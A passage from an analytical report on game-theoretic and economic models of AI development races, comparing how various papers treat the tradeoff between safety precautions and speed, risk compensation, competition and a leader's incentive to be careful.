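| Subtraction from a score | Armstrong and colleagues | One point of score for each unit of safety | Precautions whose cost changes as a team takes more of them |
| Speed multiplier | Han and colleagues | The extra speed of unsafe development | Partial precautions within a round; a safe developer beating an unsafe one |
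| Split budget | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources that could have gone into speed | Spending that improves speed and safety together |
| Waiting in order to learn | Gan | A later finish | Becoming safer by doing more safety work at the same speed |
| Safety threshold that advances on its own | Fudenberg and Koh | Progress given up while the threshold catches up | Safety work by a developer that moves the threshold |

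A precaution cannot help a developer finish sooner in any of these models. To assess the first three, it would help to know how much time or performance developers lose when they test a system or make it more reliable. In the last two, safety improves over time, so the important question is how quickly safety knowledge grows. If it hardly grew, waiting would achieve little even if everyone agreed to it.

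The models also treat time differently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) classifies both the 2013 model and the split-budget model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static games, in which firms decide only once. The companies in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it throughout.

### How much of the haste comes from competition

A developer with no rivals might still hurry because it wants the benefits of AI sooner. The fact that developers in a race move fast therefore doesn't show how much of their speed comes from competition. Two of the 2026 papers try to separate these motives.

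Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. They find that firms in a more fragmented industry put more of their resources into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Because total resources are fixed, the added risk comes from rivalry and not from a larger overall effort.

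Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that they still race above that size, where achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe from a finished AGI, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A limit on resources could therefore delay AGI and also make it more dangerous. They suggest that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can help, though only in some environments.

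Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much of the haste in AI development comes from competition. His model covers a takeoff period, which starts when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

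Companies in Gan's model have three reasons to hurry. They prefer profits now to profits later. Each counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is a third of the industry's total. Each also wants to arrive before the others to improve its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan calls the second reason the hazard externality and the third the contest.

He compares them by how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. If a common rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for getting their profits later. A company that counts only a third of the loss needs three times as much, or 0.75 points. The contest adds another 7.5 points, so a racing company would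 accept the delay only for a reduction of about 8.3 points.

The table shows what the companies do when Gan removes one or both of the competitive forces. (The 37 months is calculated from his formula for arrival dates.)

| Forces at work | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
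| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the loss acts as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction when averaged over both orders.

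These percentages depend heavily on how dangerous the takeoff is. The 75 percent and the 18 months are judgments rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers the danger at full speed to 25 percent, the contest's share of the gap becomes 69 percent if he removes the contest first and 20 percent if he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, which is less than the hazard externality's share.

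The strength of the contest is also partly an assumption. Gan chose the value at which racing companies would spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. With that value, a one-year head start over two equally advanced rivals gives a company a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. Impatience and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, and the model attributes the rest to the contest by construction. Gan acknowledges that the calibration largely determines this split. If real companies hurry for some reason that the model omits, such as national rivalry or the belief that AI is fairly safe, the calculation would count that haste as an effect of the prize too.

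How hard companies race could depend a great deal on their beliefs about safety. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, fits Gan's target, because even without a prize the companies would want to spend more than half their computing power on capability research. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe. His own figures aren't directly comparable, because they assume a takeoff at full speed and so should be higher. But a company whose leaders believed the survey estimates might race just as hard with no rival behind it.

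The benefit of slowing down also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps accumulating. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If Gan sets the learning rate to zero, a slower takeoff only means more months spent with dangerous systems, and even companies under a common rule wouldn't slow down.

Under those assumptions, the number of companies has a large effect. Two racing companies devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Four or five companies devote 95 percent and face an 81 percent probability. Each company that Gan adds brings its own computing power, so this experiment differs from the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ran.

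If one company alone slows to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three companies.

Extra safety work helps less than it might because companies take more risk once a safety improvement has made each risky step less dangerous, an effect called risk compensation. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and speed didn't change, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to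 safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In his model, it could reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but it wouldn't slow the race.

### When a larger disaster deters nobody

In Gan's model, a company still slows down if the danger is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that in some races a company would not slow down, however large the disaster. Tan models when to deploy a finished technology. Two players each watch for the right moment, and the first to act takes almost everything.

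In a simplified version, let V be the value of going first, q the probability that deployment causes a disaster, and D the harm that disaster would do to each player. A player who goes first expects V − qD. If its rival goes first instead, it gets no prize but still faces the risk of disaster, so it expects −qD. The qD terms cancel, leaving a difference of V, so making D larger doesn't change the decision.

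With V = 10 and q = 0.2, going first has a negative expected payoff when D is above 50, yet each player still prefers it to letting the other go first. Tan calls the set of conditions where this happens the "suicide region". It grows as D grows, because the players still deploy as the outcome gets worse. Each player will deploy too early for society's good even if it fully counts its own loss of D, because a disaster causes the two players a combined loss of 2D.

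The disaster cancels out only if the danger is the same whoever goes first. Suppose the rival is more careful and its system would cause a disaster only one time in ten. A player who holds back then loses the prize but lowers the risk of disaster by 0.1, so holding back is better when D is above 100. The disaster doesn't cancel out in the 2013 model either, because each team's precautions change how likely a disaster is if that team wins.

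Tan proposes two remedies, liability and sharing the prize. Liability would make the player who deploys pay for the harm, and he finds that the suicide region disappears when liability reaches 2D. Nobody could collect after an existential disaster, but Tan argues that liability could still deter a developer beforehand, because a developer who can't tell how bad a failure would be also has to worry about failures that leave people alive to sue. Sharing the prize would make finishing second less of a loss.

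Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. In that model the players decide whether to race, and if one holds back, its rival may do the same. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will press ahead by default. Under that assumption restraint can't prevent the harm, so its size gives neither player a reason to wait.

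## The objection that safety work helps developers build better systems

The race models that include precautions assume that they slow a developer down, use up its money or reduce its progress. But much safety work consists of getting a system to do what its users want, which makes it a better product. A developer who skips that kind of work may therefore fall behind.

### Safety as part of a working system

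Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared safe AI to bridges that don't fall down. Engineers treat staying up as a basic requirement of a bridge, and nobody would buy one without it. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) recounts that Russell drafted an open letter in January of that year asking researchers to look beyond making AI more powerful. The letter reads, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

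The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that published the 2013 model, quoted Russell as calling the problem of aligning AI with human values "an intrinsic part of AI", just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. He also expected the problem to come up early, because even fairly unintelligent systems need a solution to it if they work around people. For example, few people would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes injured children, even if it cleaned well.

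If Russell is right about the timing, developers will have to do a good deal of safety work to sell their early products. They would then reach the dangerous stage of a race with that work already done. A reader of the 2013 model similarly suggested in *AI arms race*, an online discussion, that teams may have to be safe "at least in some regards" to be effective in the real world.

A fusion reactor that can't contain its fuel produces no useful power, so no team could win a fusion race by skipping containment. The comparison holds for AI only if a badly aligned system also fails to work. But the careless project that Yudkowsky imagined does produce a superintelligence, and it finishes first. Russell himself was asking the field to replace the goal of pure intelligence with that of intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He would not have needed to ask if researchers couldn't pursue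 intelligence without alignment.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best practical example for the objection. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers the second one scores highly. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, worked on the method as a way to make AI systems do what people intend. It also made language models far more useful. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, while one trained on feedback will usually answer it. A company that skipped this training to save time would have had a worse chatbot to sell.

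### What customers, courts and regulators reward

Askell and colleagues describe the benefits of responsible development to a company as well as the drawbacks. Customers who can tell that a product is safer will pay more for it. Accidents damage a company's reputation, lead to lawsuits and may bring burdensome regulation. These incentives are strongest for a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

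Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. Under these conditions, a company that cuts precautions may finish first but be unable to sell its product.

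Critics of these models also question the value of finishing first. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear, and some business researchers argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that is true of AI, a developer loses little when precautions slow it down. This point is separate from Russell's because it reduces the value of speed without changing how much safety work slows development.

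### What cheaper safety does to the 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues fix the cost of safety at one point of score per unit. The following calculation, which is this report's own, lets that cost vary. Let k be the number of points a team loses for each unit of safety, so that its score is

c − ks

If k is positive, dividing every score by k keeps the teams in the same order and changes the score to c/k − s. This is the original scoring rule, except that capability runs from 0 to μ/k instead of 0 to μ. The payoffs depend only on who wins and how safe the winner is, so all the original formulas hold with μ/k in place of μ. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.

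| Cost rate of safety (k) | Equivalent μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 (the 2013 model) | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 or less | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the amount that safety work slows development removes the risk if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. If capabilities are public, even a tenfold reduction leaves a risk of about 10 percent, because some races are still close.

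If k is zero, cutting precautions doesn't raise a team's score, and it makes the team's victories less safe. If k is negative, cutting them also lowers the score. Either way, every team chooses full safety, regardless of how many rivals it has or how much it hates losing to them.

Safety work can speed up development and still leave k above zero. Askell and colleagues note that their argument requires only that safety work contribute less to speed than the other things a company could spend the money on. Suppose a month of an engineer's time brings the finish forward by one week if she spends it on reliability and by two weeks if she spends it on making the system more capable. Reliability work then speeds up the project, but the company finishes a week later than it would have with capability work, so k is positive.

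The effect of safety work on development speed probably isn't constant. A developer is likely to start with the safety work that helps the product most and eventually run out of it. Suppose safety raises a team's score until its safety level s reaches 0.7, after which each further unit lowers the score by one point. No team would stop below 0.7, because a little more safety would improve both its chance of winning and the value of a win. Above 0.7, teams would face the original tradeoff between safety and speed.

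With two teams, no information and the same values of e and μ, teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 in the original model and 0.7 in this version, which lowers the risk from 50 to 30 percent. With fifty teams, the safety level falls to 0.02 in the original model but stays at 0.7 in this one, because competition lowers safety only to the point above which more safety work would slow a team more than it helps.

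The strength of the objection depends on the level of safety up to which safety work helps developers. If it helped only up to 0.2, the two teams would still choose 0.5, and the objection would change nothing for them. Fifty teams would go down to 0.2 and face an 80 percent risk. Examples of safety work that improved a product don't settle where the benefit ends, because some would exist even if it ended at 0.2.

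### Precautions that customers do not pay for

The 2013 model represents safety with a single number, but the precautions that help sell a product may differ from those that prevent a catastrophe. Suppose each team chooses separately how reliable to make its system in everyday use and how well to guard against a rare disaster. Every team provides everyday reliability because it attracts customers, but guarding against the disaster takes time and attracts none. The danger then depends only on the second choice, which has its own positive k, so the model's original results still hold in full. The objection therefore succeeds only to the extent that the same work serves both purposes.

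Some safety work does help developers build better systems. A system that follows its instructions more closely is more useful and also less likely to pursue some other aim. But the same system may also be more useful to someone who wants help with a cyberattack. Training on human feedback also has a limit, because it rewards answers that people approve of. If they can't tell that an answer is wrong or harmful, the training doesn't discourage it.

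Askell and colleagues give several reasons why market rewards may be too weak, and most of them apply with particular force to rare disasters:

- Customers can't inspect a complex model themselves. They could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor method if the failure is irreversible.
- Companies may not know how dangerous their systems are. If they are overconfident, they will invest too little even when they would bear the whole cost of an accident.
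- Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the danger was to pedestrians and other drivers as well as to the people in the cars.
- A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of lawsuits gives it little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and a much larger one.

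They add that a sudden jump in AI capability could make customers largely irrelevant. A company whose system was a decade ahead of its rivals' might profit by undermining competitors or seizing resources, and market feedback wouldn't restrain it.

Outside pressure can also lead a developer to adopt the wrong precautions. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines when a developer can be described as trading safety against usefulness. The description fits a developer that cares about the danger but has to hurry because of a rival. It also fits one that makes limited concessions to people who understand the danger, such as its own safety staff, and lets them choose which precautions to request. In both cases, the developer adopts the precautions that reduce the most risk relative to the usefulness they sacrifice.

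A single rate of tradeoff between safety and development speed fits badly when a developer wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. Such a developer will choose whatever satisfies them while reducing usefulness the least, and that may do little about the danger. An easy and effective precaution may go unused if nobody outside the company thinks to demand it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses an economic model to show how market rewards can be strong in one part of the industry and weak in another. In the model, one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The paper's example is travel agencies whose customer service chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Such accidents harm the agencies through lost reputation or fines, but don't harm the provider. The provider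 chooses how much safety training to do and bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then does any further safety training it wants and competes for customers.

Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. Suppose, for example, that the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. His formulas then imply that two firms would choose a level of safety 15 percent above the industry optimum, and five firms a level 53 percent above it.

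More competition can still make products less safe, because adding firms also reduces the profit that each has to protect. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers safety by 17 percent. The industry optimum falls even faster, so the firms exceed it by more. Exceeding that optimum doesn't necessarily mean that products are safe enough, because it counts harm to customers and the public only where that harm costs the firms money.

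The provider has a weaker incentive. A safer model lets it charge higher fees, but it has to bargain for them and gets only part of what the firms gain, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. For example, if it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, it might collect only about a quarter of the optimal amount of safety data. This assumes that the value of its data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount, and that the firms do some training of their own. The firms would benefit from paying it to do more, but separate negotiations over fees don't lead to that outcome.

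The companies racing to build the most powerful systems are providers, not travel agencies. The firms in Tsoy's model can make up for a provider's neglect by training the system further themselves. A travel agency can correct a chatbot's legal advice this way, but it can't secure the provider's computers against thieves or stop an unsafe experiment in the provider's laboratory.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his model has no prize for finishing first. He also assumes that more safety data never makes an AI system less useful, because developers have already chosen the balance between safety and usefulness that minimizes their costs. His results therefore support the objection for ordinary product failures, but they can't test the premise that safety effort slows development, because his assumptions exclude that tradeoff.

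### When cheaper safety pays for more speed

Even if research makes safety easier to achieve, developers may use the improvement to go faster (risk compensation), as the companies in Gan's model do. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask why the systems companies deploy might be as risky several years after a breakthrough in safety research as before it.

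Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains the answer with a curve that shows the highest performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and earn more from it if it avoids a disaster. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a company can keep the same performance with a safer system. Or it can accept the old level of risk and build a more capable system, which would help it beat its rivals. The rivals can do the same, and as each company moves along the new curve toward higher performance, they may use up the whole gain in safety.

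People take more risks when they have seat belts or bicycle helmets, but Modeling Cooperation notes that this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. The effect is stronger in AI development because a company that uses a safety breakthrough only to become safer may lose to a competitor that uses it to become faster.

In some cases the total risk can even rise. Suppose two laboratories each choose between a modest design and an ambitious one. The ambitious design beats the modest one 70 percent of the time, and laboratories with the same design are equally likely to win. A laboratory gets 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, and 0 otherwise. At first, the modest design causes a disaster 10 percent of the time and the ambitious one 50 percent. A breakthrough then halves both risks, to 5 and 25 percent.

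| | Modest against modest | Ambitious against modest | Modest against ambitious | Ambitious against ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the breakthrough** | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| **After the breakthrough** | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.285 | 0.375 |

The table gives the expected payoff of the laboratory whose design comes first in each heading. Before the breakthrough, the modest design is better whatever the rival does, so both laboratories choose it and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. Afterward, the ambitious design is always better, so both choose that instead. Although each design is twice as safe as before, the risk rises to 25 percent and both laboratories are worse off.

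Lowering k can't have this effect in the 2013 model, because it only reduces the speed that careful teams give up for safety. A team that takes no precautions still has a score of c and the same chance of causing a disaster, so a team gains less by cutting precautions. In the example, this would be like leaving the risks at 5 and 25 percent and lowering the ambitious design's chance of beating the modest one from 70 to 60 percent. The laboratories would then return to the modest design. The breakthrough instead makes the ambitious design less dangerous, so a laboratory gives up less safety for the same advantage in speed.

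Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice. In the safety-performance model, it happens only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The example is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If the ambitious design had won only 60 percent of the time from the start, both laboratories would have kept the modest design and the breakthrough would have halved the risk. Risk compensation seems more likely to cancel part of the benefit of safety research than to make the research harmful.

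How much of a safety gain companies trade away for performance depends on whether they can still improve performance. Modeling Cooperation describes a performance boundary, beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this boundary, with no practical way to turn a safety breakthrough into more performance, so the whole gain goes into safety. More careful companies have held back some performance, and a small breakthrough may encourage them to pursue it. Safety research can therefore help most when companies are least careful, unless it also moves the boundary outward.

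Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related question, which is whether cheaper computing power makes a race safer. Developers in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 4 means a chance of four in five. A and B measure how productive the spending is, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow as spending increases. θ (theta) is the safety tax, which is the performance, money or time given up to make a system safer. If θ is large, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be zero or negative, which could happen if only safe systems performed well in the market.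 They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and capable. Their model therefore covers Russell's objection.

When the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 0, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent. If θ is 1, they stay the same, and if θ is 2, they fall by 29 percent, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. A policy that makes computing power scarce could reduce the danger if the safety tax is high, but increase it if Russell is right.

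Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidies that lower the price of computing power. A developer can spend the savings on performance as well as on safety. (A subsidy for safety work itself does raise investment in Tsoy's model, but the companies in that model aren't in a race.) A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. This result fails if performance is valuable for its own sake and not only as a way to win. A small subsidy can raise the chance of disaster when the safety tax is substantial.

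Helping the more careful developer isn't always safer either. If one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, subsidizing it is the better choice, provided that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, the same subsidy often reduces safety. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many sets of values but did not prove them in general. When they instead defined the careful developer as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster, they found that subsidizing its rival is often better. Cheaper computing power gives the less careful developer a lead, so it can spend more on safety, and the careful one won't cut many precautions to catch up. If the careful developer gets the subsidy instead, its rival cuts precautions to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for the added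 danger.

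## The objection that a leader can afford to be careful

Even if safety work slows development, as the tradeoff premise holds, a developer with a comfortable lead can take precautions and still finish first. A team that is a year ahead, for example, could run a six-month test like Bostrom's and still be ahead. On this view, the danger of a race depends on the gap between the first two developers as well as on how many are competing.

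The 2013 model already includes a version of this objection. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.6 ahead of nine rivals leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster, while a leader who is 0.1 ahead of a single rival leaves a 90 percent risk.

The leader's caution depends on two features of that model. The race has a finish line, so the leader can use any lead beyond what it needs to win only to improve safety. The runner-up never finishes, so only the leader's precautions matter. Later models omit one feature or the other, and in them a lead results in less safety.

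### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which the developer who is behind can also cause a disaster. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon, to gain a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. Each can see the other's level.

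In every period, each state either waits or deploys the technology. It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build or, from level 2 upward, a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology, so it wins without risk if it acts first. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, where e is enmity, and both get −1 in a disaster.

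Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The laggard can deploy only one version, which it barely understands. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it is certain to lose if it waits. If its version wins 40 percent of the time, causes a disaster 10 percent of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly, the laggard's expected payoffs are:

- −e if it waits
- −0.1 − 0.5e if it gambles

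The laggard does better by gambling when e is above 0.2. If the version wins only 5 percent of the time and is just as dangerous, gambling is better only when e is above about 0.67. A laggard therefore holds back if it doesn't much mind losing or if its technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model, where a laggard that waits may also catch up.

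A lagging state that gambles can become safer by catching up. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy a version as capable as the one it was ready to gamble on, while knowing better how to control it. In one of the paper's examples, this cuts each deployment's risk of disaster from 11 percent to 1 percent. The shared risk can then be lower when the states are tied than when one is ahead.

If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up increases the danger, because a laggard that would have stayed out while behind deploys once it draws level. The danger is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that even cutting corners wouldn't give it much chance of winning. This supports the objection, but only when the lead is very large. When the laggard is close enough to gamble on cutting corners, the leader may also hurry and deploy a riskier version of its AI to end the race before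 the laggard causes a disaster.

The leader's caution also depends on what it expects to happen in a tie. In another example, with e at 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium where the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait too. It is more willing to wait because it expects a rival that caught up to deploy only the weaker, safer version.

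The number of competitors also has a complicated effect. With three states and intermediate values of enmity and laggard capability, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard, rather than a three-way tie or a single leader. Stafford and colleagues note that outside countries might reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against adopting this as a general policy and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

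All of this requires a laggard that can win with inferior technology. That seems plausible for a cyberweapon that has to work only once, but less so for a race in which having the most capable system decides everything. Even in such a race, a laggard could cause a disaster without winning.

### A leader that controls the danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race in which the danger is still at the front but there is no finish line. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

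There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) rises or stays the same as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races, with α larger than β. (These letters have nothing to do with α and β in Jensen and colleagues' model.)

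Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which they call pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses the best time to slow down and let it catch up. Firms that are level at the threshold then advance together at speed g, with no danger. If they are level but far above the threshold, they race.

Whether each pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing forever, starting from the threshold, would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard.

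| Effective hazard | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The first cutoff is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together. Their profits grow at rate α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace, so the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below this cutoff, safety isn't worth the lost growth even if the rival cooperates.

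A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its own progress adds (1 − g)α less to its profit growth, while its rival's progress reduces its profit as much as before. A leader whose rival always races will therefore slow down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

In the paper's main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which makes both patterns equilibria. With a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level at the threshold each expect the following, per unit of current profit:

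racing: 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448

pacing: 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4

Both firms would be 16 percent better off if they paced, but neither can bring that about alone.

Suppose one firm is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to speed 0.5 while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat during that time because its own progress raises the profit as fast as the rival's progress lowers it. Racing would have raised the leader's profit by 22 percent, but with roughly a 6 percent chance of disaster.

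If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, slowing down only briefly delays the danger, and the leader loses its lead. The leader's expected payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing, so it races. If the rival would pace after catching up, the expected payoff from slowing down would be 0.3699, and the leader would slow down.

The table extends the comparison to a lower and a higher hazard, using the paper's formulas.

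| Effective hazard | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, rival never does | Leader slows, rival then paces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4167 | 0.3791 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.1 | 0.3226 | 0.3274 | 0.3699 |

At 1.1, the leader gains from slowing down even though its rival never will. In Tan's model, a larger disaster deterred nobody because the danger was the same whoever went first. Here, by contrast, the danger depends on the frontier, which only the leader can move, so a follower who slows down does nothing to reduce the danger. A leader who slows down removes the danger for as long as it stays ahead, and the greater the hazard, the more it gains by doing so.

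A lead gives a developer some control over how much danger there is, which none of its rivals has. I think this supports the objection better than the idea that a leader has spare time.

Patience also favors pacing, because the hazard tends to be highest late in a long race. Faster progress on safety does too, because the firms then give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard increases steadily with distance and is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

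Between the cutoffs, the parameters don't determine which equilibrium the firms reach. The leader's restraint depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up, much as in Stafford and colleagues' model. The firms in this version can always see each other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also study hidden progress, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Why a longer lead can make a leader less careful

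A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model earns more the larger its lead, so it has no spare lead to give up. Suppose the leader in the example is 0.4 ahead instead of 0.1. If it slows down immediately, the rival takes 0.8 units of time to catch up, and the leader's profit stays flat throughout. By the paper's formulas, the leader's expected payoff is then 0.3394, even if the rival paces after catching up. Racing forever gives 0.3448, so the leader won't slow down yet, though it might later.

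A leader choosing between slowing at once and racing forever breaks even at a lead of about 0.29. With a longer lead, it races because it has too much to lose from letting its rival catch up. This is the opposite of the 2013 model, where a longer lead always makes the leader more careful until it reaches full safety.

The two models differ on what a lead is useful for. If there is a finish line and the leader is sure to cross it first, the leader has no use for extra lead except to be careful. If a better product earns more money every day, a leader that slows down to be careful loses revenue from the start. AI companies seem to be in both positions, since they sell their current models and may also expect a large prize later. If luck plays a large part in who wins that prize, even the leader may have little time to spare. In Gan's calibration, a one-year lead gives a company little better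 than an even chance of winning, and giving up part of that year would lower its odds.

A leader can also put off pausing for too long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that are already above the safety threshold remain dangerous during a pause. If safety is only a little behind, the leader may pause until it catches up, but if safety is far behind, the leader prefers to race forever because it would lose too much profit and face too much danger while waiting. The same lead can therefore be enough for a leader to choose caution early in a race but not later.

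The follower in this model also catches up without endangering anyone, because all the danger comes from the frontier. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can cause a disaster while still behind. If real laggards can too, the leader controls only part of the danger, and a pause that brings a reckless rival within reach of winning could increase the rest.

A developer has to build a lead before it can use that lead to work on safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants the company's safety practices to spread to its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the leading company has more influence over competitors' practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If rivals speed up in response to a leader, the leader will lose some of the time it hoped to spend on safety as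 it builds its lead.

### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic has made part of its safety policy depend on whether it is ahead. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement the required safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. A footnote allowed it to weaken those safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same level without equivalent ones.

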